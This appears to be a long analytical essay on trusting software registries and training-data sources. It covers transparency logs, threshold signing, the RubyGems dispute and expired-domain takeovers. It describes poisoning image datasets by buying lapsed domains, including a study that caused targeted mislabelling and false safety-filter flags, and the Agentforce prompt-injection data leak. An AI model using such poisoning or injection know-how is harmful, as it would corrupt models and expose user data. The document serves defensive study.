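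Ruby Central first defended itself on security grounds. Its *Strengthening the Stewardship of RubyGems and Bundler* (2025) cited recent attacks on software supply chains and its duty to protect the service, and said that its control of the code would be temporary. *Our Stewardship* added that the introductory pages of both code collections already described them as "managed by Ruby Central". Ruby Central's later report gives a more practical reason. Two people who were leaving could still administer a live service, and Ruby Central had no means of its own to change that. Arko had also offered to cover on-call shifts in return for the registry's access logs, which contained personal data. Brockmeier reports that Arko replied on his blog that he wanted information only about companies, not individuals.

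The security problem was real. Fourteen of the fifteen developers whom Ruby Central removed from various GitHub teams that month had contributed no code since 2022 or earlier, including two who had never contributed any. Some of those teams controlled the registry's deployment and administration panel.

The maintainers argue that Ruby Central had no right to take the tools. Arko writes that Ruby Central broke the projects' established policies and ignored the maintainers' objections. In 2021, Ruby Central had merged with Ruby Together, a group Arko had founded to pay for maintenance. Brockmeier found nothing in the merger agreement that handed over control of the projects. Arko also argues that Ruby Central could have made its own copy of the open-source code and secured that copy.

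The two sides also disagree about the influence of sponsors. Ruby Central, which had a 2025 budget of $1.4 million, had lost a $250,000 sponsorship from the software company Sidekiq. Arko told Brockmeier he had heard directly that Ruby Central had to force him out to receive corporate sponsorship. Freedom Dumlao, a board member, wrote that Ruby Central faced a deadline to put controls in place or lose the funding that kept its services online. But its executive director, Shan Cureton, denied that funding had depended on these steps. A former employee of Shopify, the sponsor critics usually name, said two former colleagues had assured him the company made no such threat.

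Whichever account is right, ordinary users of RubyGems had no say in the change of control and little chance of noticing it. GitHub does not show outsiders who holds which role in a project. Publishing and installing continued as usual, and checking a gem's hash would not have revealed the change. None of these accounts describes an altered gem, but Ruby Central reported in March 2026 that an independent security audit had been inconclusive because key logs no longer existed. Ruby Central had also overlooked Arko's access to its cloud account, which he still had at the end of September 2025. Arko says he reported this himself; Ruby Central treated his use of the account as a security incident but found no evidence of harm.

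In October 2025 the team that develops the Ruby language took over the code of the two tools, while Ruby Central kept the registry. The board has since admitted that it did not engage the maintainers as it should have, and says it wants no single person or organisation to be a point of failure. In *a new chapter for ruby central*, board members Flores and Craycraft wrote that the community would help shape what came next. But in *Ruby Central's Destructive Legacy*, Arko (2026) wrote on 30 July that existing directors still chose new ones without public input, and that two of the five worked for companies that sponsored Ruby Central. He also said the dispute was unresolved and Ruby Central had not withdrawn a threat to sue him. Ruby Central says it did not initiate litigation and has sought an amicable settlement.

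The former maintainers set up a rival server, gem.coop. It was still active in October 2026, when Perham (2026), in *Coming soon*, announced a second year of grants for Ruby maintainers, which the gem.coop team helps run. People can publish their own gems on gem.coop, but it also copies every gem from RubyGems.org in real time. Developers can download those copies from gem.coop, but whoever controls RubyGems.org still decides who may publish under each copied gem's name.

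### Who approval leaves out

Szabo warned that a third party that everyone must trust becomes the judge of who may take part. His example was secure websites, whose owners had to get a certificate from an accepted authority. Verisign, the most popular one, charged several hundred dollars, and the paperwork took far longer than setting up the software. Free certificates have since removed most of that cost, but a registrar for training data could bring it back. If developers began to demand formal certification of data, as the NSA guidance suggests they consider, a large newspaper could probably afford it, but a volunteer who transcribes parish records probably couldn't.

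A registrar can exclude such people without ill will. The allowlist in the example left out 900 of 1,000 sources, and a registrar that wants to keep the risk low will tend to choose organisations with security staff and long histories. If it added 100 small sites, each with the same 1% risk as a source in the open collection, the chance of at least one bad source would rise from 18.6% to about 70%. npm's rule for disputed names also tends to favour the better-known party, because it depends on what most users would expect.

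The earlier warning that filters can erase marginalised people's experiences concerns filters that judge content. It extends to allowlists by analogy and does not measure what any particular allowlist removed. The concern is more specific for smaller languages. Carlini and colleagues note that multilingual datasets tend to depend on Wikipedia more than English ones do, and that multilingual BERT, an early language model, was trained entirely on Wikipedia in 104 languages. If a strict list leaves a small language with little besides Wikipedia, a few dozen volunteer editors may largely determine how models use that language, so exclusion would concentrate risk among the sources as well as at the registrar.

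Szabo thought that designers should sometimes accept a small weakness instead of appointing a third party to remove it. His example was SSH, a tool for logging in to remote computers, which people could use without a certificate authority. This left the first connection open to attack, but he knew of no case where an attacker had used that weakness to breach a user's privacy. An AI developer could similarly decide that poisoning is too rare to justify appointing a registrar. That would be riskier, because a developer who is wrong cannot easily remove the poison from a finished model.

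### Trust that was already there

Defenders of approval can reply that open collection already depends on a few parties, whom developers usually have not named. Carlini and colleagues write that today's web-scale datasets "hinge on implicit trust". In the left-pad case, for example, developers had relied on Koçulu and npm long before March 2016, and many discovered this only when their software stopped building. Likewise, a handful of people could administer RubyGems.org for years before the dispute made their names more widely known.

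Szabo concedes that no security protocol is free of such assumptions. He advises identifying each trusted party, stating exactly what it has to do, and estimating the cost and risk. This is easier with a named registrar than with a crawl that nobody in particular is responsible for.

The reply also changes the calculation. Suppose everyone, with or without an allowlist, uses the same downloader, which has its own 0.5% yearly chance of a failure that spoils all the data. The expected poisoned share is then about 1.5% for the open collection and 1.2% for the allowlist. The chance that all the data is bad is 0.5% for the open collection and about 1% for the allowlist. Approval still adds a point of failure, but it roughly doubles a risk developers already faced.

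How much risk approval concentrates at the registrar depends on the powers that come with it. Someone who keeps a plain allowlist can add or remove sources, but a dissatisfied developer can copy the list and edit it. The administrators of a package registry can also reassign an existing name, as npm did with kik. That power is harder to escape because people who move to a rival server usually want the old names to lead to the same packages.

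## The case for dividing the registrar's power and making it visible

A hash check does not protect users from the maintainer. A dishonest maintainer, or an intruder in the maintainer's systems, could publish one list of images to the world and send a single company a slightly different list with its own matching hashes, and both lists would pass the check. Carlini and colleagues knew that their defences assumed honest maintainers. They proposed that, in the longer term, maintainers put every address, caption and hash on public record, so that all users could confirm they had the same list. Such a record should also help people find false captions and expired addresses. The researchers wanted something similar for snapshots and downloader tools, because someone could put malicious code in the copy of a tool that only certain users receive.

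Supporters of this third position accept that approval moves trust to the registrar. They would require several parties to agree before the registrar's record changes, and publish every change where outsiders can check it. Both measures are needed because several officials can agree in private on a harmful change, and publishing changes doesn't stop a lone operator from making one.

### How a transparency log works

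A transparency log is a public, append-only record in which outsiders can detect later changes or deletions. Most logs use a Merkle tree, a way of combining many hashes into one, so that users can check one entry without downloading all of them.

Suppose a log for an image dataset has four entries, and the third contains the address, caption and hash of the veterinary clinic's spaniel. The operator hashes each entry to get *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄, then hashes these in pairs, and finally hashes the two results together:

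*h*₁₂ = H(*h*₁, *h*₂)

*h*₃₄ = H(*h*₃, *h*₄)

root = H(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄)

A change to any entry changes the root. Transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, a guide for people who build such logs, compares the root to a snapshot of all the records. The operator signs each root and so cannot later deny having published it.

To confirm that the spaniel is in the log, a user needs only the entry, the signed root and an inclusion proof, here *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. The user hashes the entry to get *h*₃, combines it with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, and combines that with *h*₁₂. If the result equals the root, the entry is in the log. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log of a billion entries, the proof needs about 30 hashes, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. That is 960 bytes, at 32 bytes per SHA-256 hash.

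A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. If a log of four entries gains four more, the new root is the hash of the old root together with *h*₅₆₇₈, which summarises the new entries. A user who kept the old root asks for *h*₅₆₇₈, combines it with the old root and compares the result with the new root. If they match, the first four entries are still there, unaltered and in the same order. Logs of other sizes can need a few more hashes, but the proof stays short.

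### Witnesses

A dishonest operator can still keep two logs, showing one to a single user and the other to everyone else. Both logs grow properly and produce valid proofs. Log designers call this a split view. It resembles split-view poisoning, except that the log's operator, rather than a website, shows different things to different people.

Users could catch the operator by comparing roots, but few would bother, so a witness does it for them. As Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains, a witness remembers the last root it signed for each log. When the operator presents a new root, the witness checks the consistency proof and signs the root only if the new log extends the old one. One honest witness is enough to establish that the log it sees is append-only. To rule out a split view, users need several witnesses and should accept a root only if enough of them have signed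 it.

Suppose users require signatures from 10 of 15 witnesses. Two conflicting roots would need 20 signatures between them, so at least five witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness never does. If users required only eight signatures, one dishonest witness could be enough to get both roots accepted. A higher threshold is safer but makes the log more likely to stall. With a threshold of 10, it stalls whenever six witnesses are offline.

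Witnesses do not read the entries in a log. This keeps their work light and lets the same witness serve logs for certificates, firmware and packages, but it also means a witness would sign the root of a log full of poisoned images.

### Approval by several key holders

A log exposes a bad change but does not stop one person from making it. Threshold approval prevents this by requiring signatures from at least *t* of *n* possible signers. With recent failures in mind, Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues built it into The Update Framework, a system designed to keep software updates safe even after attackers obtain some of its keys (*Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, 2010). In August 2008, an intruder at Red Hat, which makes a widely used version of Linux, got malicious versions of a program signed with the company's key. Red Hat believed that special hardware had kept the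 key itself safe, but users had no secure way to stop trusting the key.

The Update Framework also divides the work among roles with separate keys. The targets role lists the available files and their hashes, the release role specifies which lists belong together, and the timestamp role confirms that a user has the latest version. The root role decides which keys are valid for each role, including its own. To deliver a malicious file, an attacker must control either the root role or all three of the others. Samuel and colleagues advise requiring signatures from more than one key for the root and targets roles. A single key is usually enough for the release and timestamp roles, since an attacker who controls only one of them can do little damage.

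A role can delegate part of its power. A prototype for PyPI gave each of more than 8,000 libraries its own role, whose keys could approve only that library. A registrar for training data could similarly let a newspaper's key approve only the newspaper's archive. The Update Framework's *Security* adds that trust should expire unless someone renews it. An allowlist based on this principle would drop the clinic's website after, say, a year if nobody had confirmed that the clinic still controlled it.

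The signing project Sigstore uses such a threshold for its own root keys. According to CNCF's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021), the project chose five key holders from different companies, industries and regions, who created their keys on hardware tokens during a live stream. In 2024 the default threshold was three of the five.

If each of five key holders has an independent 1% chance of compromise in a year, the chance that at least three are compromised is:

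10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001, or 0.001%

The three terms are the probabilities that exactly three, four and five holders are compromised. The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of possible groups of three and four holders. The table applies the formula to the previous section's invented allowlist of 100 sources, where a single registrar had a 0.5% chance of failure.

| Measure, over one year | One registrar | Three of five key holders |
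|---|---|---|
| Expected poisoned share | about 0.7% | about 0.2% |
| Chance of at least one bad source | about 18.6% | about 18.1% |
| Chance that every source is bad | about 0.5% | about 0.001% |

The threshold nearly eliminates the risk that every source fails at once. But it does very little for a developer worried about backdoors, because attackers can still compromise an approved source directly, and a single compromised source may be enough to plant one.

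### When key holders share an employer or a screen

The 0.001% figure assumes that the risks to the five keys are independent. If all five holders use the same signing software, and it has a 0.5% yearly chance of a flaw that exposes every key, the total risk is about 0.501%, or about 500 times higher. If three of the five holders work for one company, an intruder who breaks into it may get all three keys. If the chance of such a break-in is 1%, the threshold is no safer than a single key.

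Samuel and colleagues warn that a small organisation will probably store many of its keys together, which makes them only as secure as a single key. They advise using different types of keys and generating them with different software. They also say that nobody can clearly quantify the probability of compromise, so the 1% above is only an illustration.

Cryptocurrency owners often rely on thresholds, so thefts of it provide real examples. Ronin, a network built for an online game, required five of nine keys to approve a withdrawal. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, held four of them. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, another group, the Axie DAO, put Sky Mavis on an allowlist in November 2021 so that the company could sign on its behalf during a busy period. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the access. Breaking into Sky Mavis in March 2022 was therefore enough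 for attackers to obtain all five signatures, and they took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million dollar-linked coins. Ronin responded by adding validators, the computers that hold the keys, with a long-term goal of more than 100. That would help only to the extent that different organisations control them.

In February 2025, thieves took $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, describes this as reportedly the largest cryptocurrency theft ever. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) points out that at least three people had to approve each transfer from the wallet. But they all relied on one company's approval software, which attackers had altered to show them a harmless transaction. Five people who approve changes to an allowlist through the same web page would face a similar danger. Ideally, each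 would examine the proposed change with different software.

A threshold also has less effect on disputes than on break-ins. If npm had given keys to five of its employees in 2016, they would probably still have transferred the name "kik", because the company had made that decision under its own policy. A threshold across organisations might have mattered more at RubyGems, where a single administrator handed over control at Ruby Central's request. But it could have left the two sides deadlocked, with neither able to remove the old accounts that worried Ruby Central. A registrar that needs three signatures for everything will be slower to withdraw a malicious package, so it may be wise to require fewer signatures to suspend an entry than to add one.

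### Building or collecting the same thing twice

Key holders usually approve something that one party made, whereas in independent rebuilding several parties make it separately. Each rebuilder builds the package from the project's published source code on its own machines and publishes the result. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces an identical file, anyone can check whether the results match by comparing their hashes.

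SLSA recommends independent rebuilding as a complement to provenance attestations. In the TanStack attack, the malicious code reached the packages through a contaminated cache of files that the project reused between builds. A rebuilder with its own machines would not have used that cache, so its clean package would not have matched the malicious one. Rebuilding gives no protection if the published source code is malicious, because every rebuilder will produce the same bad package.

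For a dataset, the equivalent would be to have several parties collect the same pages and compare hashes. Starling Lab's *Witness Servers* (2024) describes a prototype that does something similar for legal evidence. When a researcher saves a web page, institutions such as Harvard's Library Innovation Lab save it at the same moment with their own equipment and sign their copies. Comparing copies would expose a collector who altered a page, or a website that served special content to one collector, but it would miss the false claim about the weedkiller because the gardening website shows that claim to every visitor.

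Matching hashes are also harder to get from web pages than from software. *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* (2019) proposed storing the hashes of archived pages in several independent archives, because an intruder who alters an archive's pages can probably alter its hashes too. But Aturban, Klein and colleagues (2023) found in *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web* that even archived pages, which are supposed to stay fixed, seldom give the same hash on every download. They downloaded each of 16,627 pages from 17 archives 39 times over 442 days. About 88% of the pages gave more than one hash, and about one in six of those gave a different hash every time. Common causes include programs that run when the page opens and banners that the archive adds.

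The researchers hashed each page together with its images, style sheets and programs. Collectors who compared only the main text, or a single image file, would probably get far fewer false alarms. Those comparing text would have to agree on how to extract it, and shared extraction software would be another common point of failure.

Cost is a further obstacle. A second party might save money by collecting only a random sample, but the sample would probably miss a small attack. If someone had altered 250 pages in a crawl of a billion, a sample of 10,000 pages would have about a 0.25% chance of including any of them, and a sample of a million would have about a 22% chance.

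Carlini and colleagues mention a different kind of agreement, in which a developer trusts an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites. But the rule would also exclude the clinic's spaniel image, which appears on only one site. It would favour widely copied material, just as a strict allowlist favours large organisations.

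### Proposals for dataset logs

Several researchers have designed ways to commit to a dataset with a hash tree. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, designed one for labelled sound recordings. Each entry combines a recording's identifier, its label, and the hashes of the sound file and of the features computed from it, so changing a single label changes the root. The training software recomputes the root before it loads any data and stops if the two roots don't match. Dahme suggests publishing the root in an append-only log, so that nobody can quietly replace both the dataset and its root.

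A developer cannot tell from a mismatched root alone where the fault in a large dataset is. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (2026) addresses this by giving each column of a table its own branch of the tree, and each named block of a model's weights its own entry, so that a developer can trace a mismatch to, for example, the column of labels. The root goes on a public blockchain, a ledger that many parties maintain together, although so far only on a test network.

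Other designs protect data that a company does not want to publish. The system in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) groups the records of a training run into a hash tree and puts only the root on a blockchain. The records stay private, but anyone who receives a record and its proof can check that it belongs to the tree. *SciCheck* (2026), which also uses a hash tree to commit to the stages of a training run, notes a weakness in an earlier scheme called proof-of-learning. Developers saved intermediate versions of a model so that a checker could repeat part of the training, but later researchers showed that a cheat could fabricate records that passed the check with less work than honest training. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) likewise states that its own hash tree protects the integrity of the records but does not prove that the training was correct.

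Public logs are already in use for software. Google's Go Checksum Database records the hashes of packages in the Go programming language, and other logs cover Sigstore signatures, Android software and device firmware. Dataset logs appear to be at an earlier stage. The work published by late 2026 consists of designs, prototypes and test deployments. None of it describes a public log with independent witnesses that makers of large training datasets routinely use, though someone may be running a small or private one. *SciCheck* reported in November 2026 that existing tools for verifying machine learning data and training did not produce a record that outsiders could audit independently.

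### Who would watch a dataset log

A log works only if people read the entries and recognise bad ones. A speaker whose 2024 slides are on the website of IACR, an association of cryptologists, asked what the entries are, who can add them, and who monitors them. Companies have an obvious reason to look for certificates issued in their names, yet people have overlooked wrongly issued certificates in public logs. The veterinary clinic has much less reason to check how an image dataset describes its spaniel.

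The clinic would also find this difficult. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that a log cannot prove that a search has returned every matching entry, so a dishonest search service could hide the bad ones. A careful verifier therefore downloads the entire log, as the verifier for the Go Checksum Database does. At 200 bytes an entry, a log for LAION-5B would come to a terabyte. A verifiable map, which is a different data structure, can support trustworthy searches, and a charity or university could watch on behalf of small websites, though someone would have to pay for this work.

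Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals, so it took six days to notice the Ronin theft, even though the attackers moved the money in two very large transactions on a public blockchain. With training data, six days might be too long, because a model may already have learned from the poisoned data. Developers could wait after a dataset's root is published before they start training, though this would help only if somebody used the time to inspect the data. npm's staged publishing similarly holds a new version until a maintainer approves it.

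### Few operators, and another list

So far, fairly few organisations run logs and witnesses, and they are not very independent. Google's TrustFabric team maintains the company's certificate logs, writes software that other log operators use, and runs witnesses. It has also placed 15 small devices, called ArmoredWitnesses, with trusted custodians around the world. Spreading them out makes it harder to coerce the team or disable the whole network at once. But Transparency.dev acknowledges that all 15 rely on TrustFabric's reputation, and calls for more independent operators. In the earlier calculation, a user who required signatures from 10 of these 15 devices could not count them as 10 independent checks.

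As of April 2026, the other witnesses the team listed on Transparency.dev were for development and staging, and its production witness was still in preparation. Smaller operators have overlapping roles in other ways. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a test witness that runs in the same process as some of the company's own certificate logs. IPng Networks, a small network operator, also runs both logs and witnesses, according to its *Certificate Transparency*. It retired one of its logs because of a bug in TesseraCT, software from the TrustFabric team, and its witnesses use software that the same team started.

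All three organisations direct log operators to the shared lists at witness-network.org or take logs from them. Witnesses need some way to learn which logs to follow, so the system meant to check registrars has its own allowlist. Whoever keeps this list has much less power than npm. Leaving a log off the list denies it signatures from these witnesses, but does not alter the log or transfer anyone's name. The log's operator can also see the omission and look for other witnesses.

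A public log of ownership changes would have helped in the disputes over kik and RubyGems. Users could have seen immediately that a name or an administrator's powers had changed hands, although they would still have had to judge whether the change was legitimate. A log also doesn't establish whether content is true, so a page with the false claim about the weedkiller would have a valid inclusion proof. If someone later recognises the claim as false, the log could help investigators find who added the page and which datasets contain it.

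## Expired domains and whether an approved name stays in the same hands

A log of ownership changes is useful only if the registrar finds out when a name changes hands. npm knew that kik had a new holder because it made the transfer itself. A domain name changes hands outside the systems that approve it, for example when its holder stops renewing it and someone else buys it. Their lists stay the same, so the buyer inherits the approval. Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Zombies in Alternate Realities* that other systems cannot subscribe to notices of these changes.

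Critics of source approval can therefore argue that approving a name means approving everyone who will ever hold it. Supporters can reply that a registrar is free to check approved names again. Which side is closer to the truth depends mostly on how often approved names lapse and whether anyone rechecks them.

### Expired domains in image datasets

Carlini and colleagues looked for expired domains in ten datasets of image addresses. They looked up every domain in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it. They later added three datasets from 2023. The share of data on expired domains ranged from 0.09% to 6.48% across the 13 datasets. The table shows seven of them, and its last column multiplies this share by the size of the dataset.

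| Dataset | Released | Share on expired domains | Approximate number of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 4,000 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | 96,000 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 34,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 2.9 million |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 11.3 million |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 6.7 million |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 0.09% | 320,000 |

Older datasets generally have a larger share of their images on expired domains, but newer ones are so big that a small share can still be millions of images. On the day COYO-700M was released, 30 August 2022, someone with $1,000 could already have bought domains that hosted 0.1% of its images, or about 750,000.

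At July 2023 prices, an attacker could buy domains holding at least 0.01% of each dataset for no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 41,000 images. The researchers replaced only 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset and trained an image model on it. The model then mislabelled the targeted pictures 60% of the time. In a second test, replacing 1,000 images caused a safety filter to wrongly flag a chosen picture in more than 90% of attempts.

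These figures probably understate how many names had changed owners. A domain that a stranger had already bought would usually have a working record again, so the lookups would not have shown it as expired.

### Who still downloads old lists

An expired domain in an old dataset is a threat only if people still download the dataset. To check whether they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of the ten original datasets, the three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random, and logged requests for a year from August 2022. Their server returned only a "not found" error, so they poisoned nothing. Each domain's home page explained the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner, but nobody got in touch.

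The server received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from search engines and other crawlers. Requests from one internet address counted as a download of a dataset only if they covered at least 90% of the dataset's images on the purchased domains, including some on all six, and if at least half of all requests from that address were for those images. For Conceptual Captions 3M, these rules reduced the count from 2,401 internet addresses a month to 64.

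Even with this strict count, the researchers found more than 800 downloads over six months that a malicious owner could have poisoned. The true number is probably higher, because the count excludes anyone who spread a download over several internet addresses or who fetched only part of a dataset, as was common with the largest ones.

### Signs of real use, and later figures

Carlini and colleagues also looked for domains that had a new owner and now served different images. They found one among the domains with more than ten images in Conceptual Captions 3M. It belonged to a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. An exact comparison of files flagged two more, but these still had their original owners, who had temporarily let the domain record lapse and had re-encoded the pictures.

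LAION-400M was harder to search because, by April 2022, about 4.1 million of its 5.6 million domains hosted at least one changed image. The researchers inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and none looked malicious. This is fairly good evidence that nobody had attacked these two datasets on a large scale by 2022, but it can't rule out a small attack or a later one.

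There seems to be no newer public count of expired domains in training datasets. The nearest figure comes from *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026), which describes a crawl of DataComp, another large list of image addresses. The crawler tried about 372 million addresses, and 76.1% still returned a file. Some of the other 89 million may be on expired domains, but others may have failed because the website moved its images or blocked the crawler.

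Criminals buy expired domains. According to SC Media's *Cybercriminals invest millions in expired domains for illicit activities* (2026), the security company Infoblox found that people register about 65,000 expired domains a day, nearly one in five of all new registrations. One group spent over $7 million on more than 10,000 of them, for illegal streaming and to control malware. Criminals want these domains because they keep their visitors, incoming links and good reputation with security software. None of this concerns training data, but it means that someone may soon buy a lapsed domain with a good history.

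### The takeover of a PyPI package

Package registries can have the same weakness in their accounts. A publisher registers with an email address, and the registry treats control of that address as evidence of identity. If the address's domain lapses, whoever registers it next can receive the publisher's email.

This happened to the PyPI package ctx in May 2022. Durbin (2022), the Python Software Foundation's director of infrastructure, reported that someone re-registered the expired domain behind the owner's email address and gained control of the account within 15 minutes. The attacker deleted the original releases and uploaded malicious copies. Developers downloaded the package more than 27,000 times over the next ten days, according to Risky Biz News. The malicious files came from an account that PyPI had verified, and nobody had broken into PyPI's own systems.

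PyPI's *Account Takeover and Malicious Replacement of ctx Project* (2022) advises users to request an exact version of a package and check its hash, which would have blocked the malicious copies. The attack depended on users who automatically installed the latest version. But a user who wants security fixes must eventually accept a new version, and the old version's hash can't show whether the new one comes from the same person.

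In 2025 PyPI began checking the domains in its users' email addresses. PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) describes what usually happens after a domain's registration expires. The owner has up to 45 days to renew at the normal price, then 30 days to recover the domain for a higher fee. Five days after that, anyone can register it. PyPI now checks daily for changes in status. When a domain enters the 30-day stage, PyPI stops treating email addresses at that domain as verified and no longer sends password resets to them.

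Between June and August 2025, PyPI withdrew verification from more than 1,800 email addresses, about 1,500 of them in the first batch. It does not appear to have published a later total. There is no way to tell how many of these addresses an attacker would have used if PyPI had not acted. Many of the accounts also had a second login factor, which PyPI has required of every account active since the start of 2024.

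PyPI acknowledges that its check misses domains that change hands without expiring, because PyPI assumes both parties to such a transfer are acting legitimately. The check would miss a sale like the one in the earlier example, where the owner of a gardening website quietly sold it to a spammer.

### The same weakness in other registries

PyPI's case was not unusual. *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2021) examined maintainers' email domains across 1.63 million npm packages and estimated that more than 2,818 maintainers had addresses on expired domains. The researchers reported this to npm.

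Attackers have used the weakness more recently in the Snap Store, where Canonical distributes Linux software. *Malware Peddlers Are Now Hijacking Snap Publisher Domains* (popey, 2026), by a former Canonical employee, describes how scammers took over established publishers' accounts through the publishers' expired domains, then released updates designed to steal cryptocurrency. He identified two such domains and suspects there are more. Users had learned to distrust new publishers, but these accounts had years of legitimate history. He suggests Canonical could monitor publishers' domains for expiry or require a second login factor.

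Account names, like domains, can pass to strangers after their owners give them up. AI agents often use outside tools through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol standard, and several registries list these servers. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found that the registries still listed servers whose owners had deleted or renamed their GitHub accounts. It counted 304 renamed accounts whose old names strangers could claim. One registry, mcp.so, also listed servers under 111 deleted accounts.

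### The .mobi server

Rechecking who controls an approved domain requires a reliable ownership record, but the address used to look up that record may be out of date. WHOIS is an old service for looking up domain ownership, and each domain ending, such as .com or .mobi, has its own WHOIS server. The .mobi server moved to a new address some years ago, and the domain used for its old address expired in December 2023.

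The security company watchTowr bought the old domain and set up a server there on 30 August 2024, according to its report *We Spent $20 To Achieve RCE* (2024). By 4 September, more than 135,000 systems had sent the server 2.5 million queries. These systems included government mail servers, well-known security tools and several certificate authorities. Domain Incite notes that one of the registrars still using the old address belonged to the company that runs .mobi.

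Some certificate authorities used WHOIS to decide whom to contact before issuing a certificate. watchTowr showed that GlobalSign, one of these authorities, would have accepted false contact details for a Microsoft domain. In GlobalSign's incident report, Bonjean (2024) explains that the company kept its own list of WHOIS servers and had no process for updating it when the official list changed. GlobalSign found no wrongly issued .mobi certificates, but it revoked 264 certificates across 14 domain endings because it could no longer rely on the checks behind them. For some of those certificates, GlobalSign had reused an earlier check for the same customer and domain.

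GlobalSign corrected its list, then switched off automated WHOIS checks. It had concluded that even the official list was unreliable, because its publisher cannot make the operators of domain endings keep their entries current. A registrar that re-checks domains also has to ask where its information comes from and who maintains that source.

### The lapsed domain on Salesforce's allowlist

In 2025 the security company Noma found an expired domain on an allowlist at Salesforce, which sells customer-management software. The list contained outside domains that the company's systems treated as safe to communicate with. Salesforce Ben reports that the expired domain was for sale. By buying it and exploiting weaknesses in Agentforce, Salesforce's system of AI agents, an attacker could have extracted customer data through a destination that Salesforce had approved.

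Noma reported the vulnerability to Salesforce on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce introduced new protections on 8 September, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025). The Hacker News (2025) reports that Salesforce regained control of the domain and now lets its AI agents send output only to addresses on a trusted list. Noma says the new controls also ensure that Salesforce maintains its trusted domains. Without that maintenance, the new list could fail in the same way as the old one.

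The Salesforce case involved no training data, but it is the clearest public example of an allowlist that approved a domain name nobody held. If a large company with a security team can make this mistake, a small group of researchers who maintain an image dataset could easily make it too.

### How much difference a second check makes

Thottungal Valapu and colleagues compared systems that approve people because they control a domain, and counted the approvals that remained valid after that control ended. One system was Maven Central, a registry for Java packages, where publishers' names are based on their domains. Another was the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which can link domains to cryptocurrency wallets with or without a permanent blockchain entry.

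| System | When it checks control of the domain | Approvals that outlived it |
|---|---|---|
| ENS, permanent entry | Once | 24% |
| Maven Central | Once | 15% |
| Website certificates for new domains | Once for each certificate, which then expires | about 3% |
| ENS, no permanent entry | At every use | None |

The comparison is somewhat uneven. The certificate study covered about six months, while Maven Central's approvals go back some 20 years, and only 1,882 domains had a permanent ENS entry. In the version of ENS without permanent entries, more than 10,000 links stopped working after late 2025 when the domain record behind them disappeared. All of them would have remained if they had been permanent entries.

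Thottungal Valapu and colleagues found 214 names in Maven Central under which someone had published new versions after the domain lapsed and was registered again. The publisher could have been the new holder of the domain or the old one, who keeps the account after losing the domain. They did not compare the packages' contents or signing keys, so they don't know whether any were malicious. Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, said in 2024 that it had disabled accounts with expired domains. Some of the 214 names had new releases as late as 2026, so Sonatype probably missed a few.

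The risk also accumulates across sources and years if nobody rechecks the approvals. Take the invented allowlist of 100 sources from the earlier calculation, and suppose that each domain has a 1% chance per year of lapsing and going to a new owner. The chance that at least one domain has a new owner is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, after one year and 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or over 99%, after five. By then, about five of the 100 domains will have new owners. Most of them may only want to show advertisements, but the earlier calculation's yearly risk of 0.2% per source would still be far too low.

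A yearly second check would find these changes, but often months too late. On the schedule that PyPI describes, a domain spends at least 35 days in the last two stages before anyone else can register it, so checking every 30 days would always reveal the warning in time. Some country domains, such as those ending in .de, follow other schedules and may need more frequent checks.

No schedule of this kind will detect a private sale. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues could not detect such sales because the registration date stays the same and privacy rules hide most owners' names. A registrar could ask each source to confirm its identity regularly, or tie approval to a secret key as well as a domain. The buyer of a lapsed domain would not have the key, although a spammer who bought the whole gardening website might get it too.

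### Who has to check

The owner of a domain can prevent this by renewing it, as popey advises publishers to do. But many domains lapse because their owners no longer need them. If the veterinary clinic closes, its former owner has little reason to keep paying for the domain just to protect image datasets.

The registrar is better placed to check domains, because one check protects everyone who uses its list. Looking for expired domains is also quick. Carlini and colleagues limited themselves to 500 lookups a second, and at that rate checking all 5.6 million domains in LAION-400M would take about three hours. Expired domains that someone has already bought are harder to find, because the registrar needs registration dates, which some countries' domain operators don't publish. If the registration date is later than the day the maintainer collected the page, the domain has probably changed owners.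 Checking dates this way should not cause too many false alarms, because *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) followed 85 websites through old copies in Common Crawl and found that they did not continually add links to newly registered domains.

*VisoGender* (2023), a dataset for measuring gender bias, commits its maintainers to testing its links every six months and inspecting a random sample of the images. This is unusually careful, but a domain could still lapse and be bought between checks. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) avoids the problem by storing the images itself, partly because links to the open web would need regular monitoring. It can do this because the images are in the public domain.

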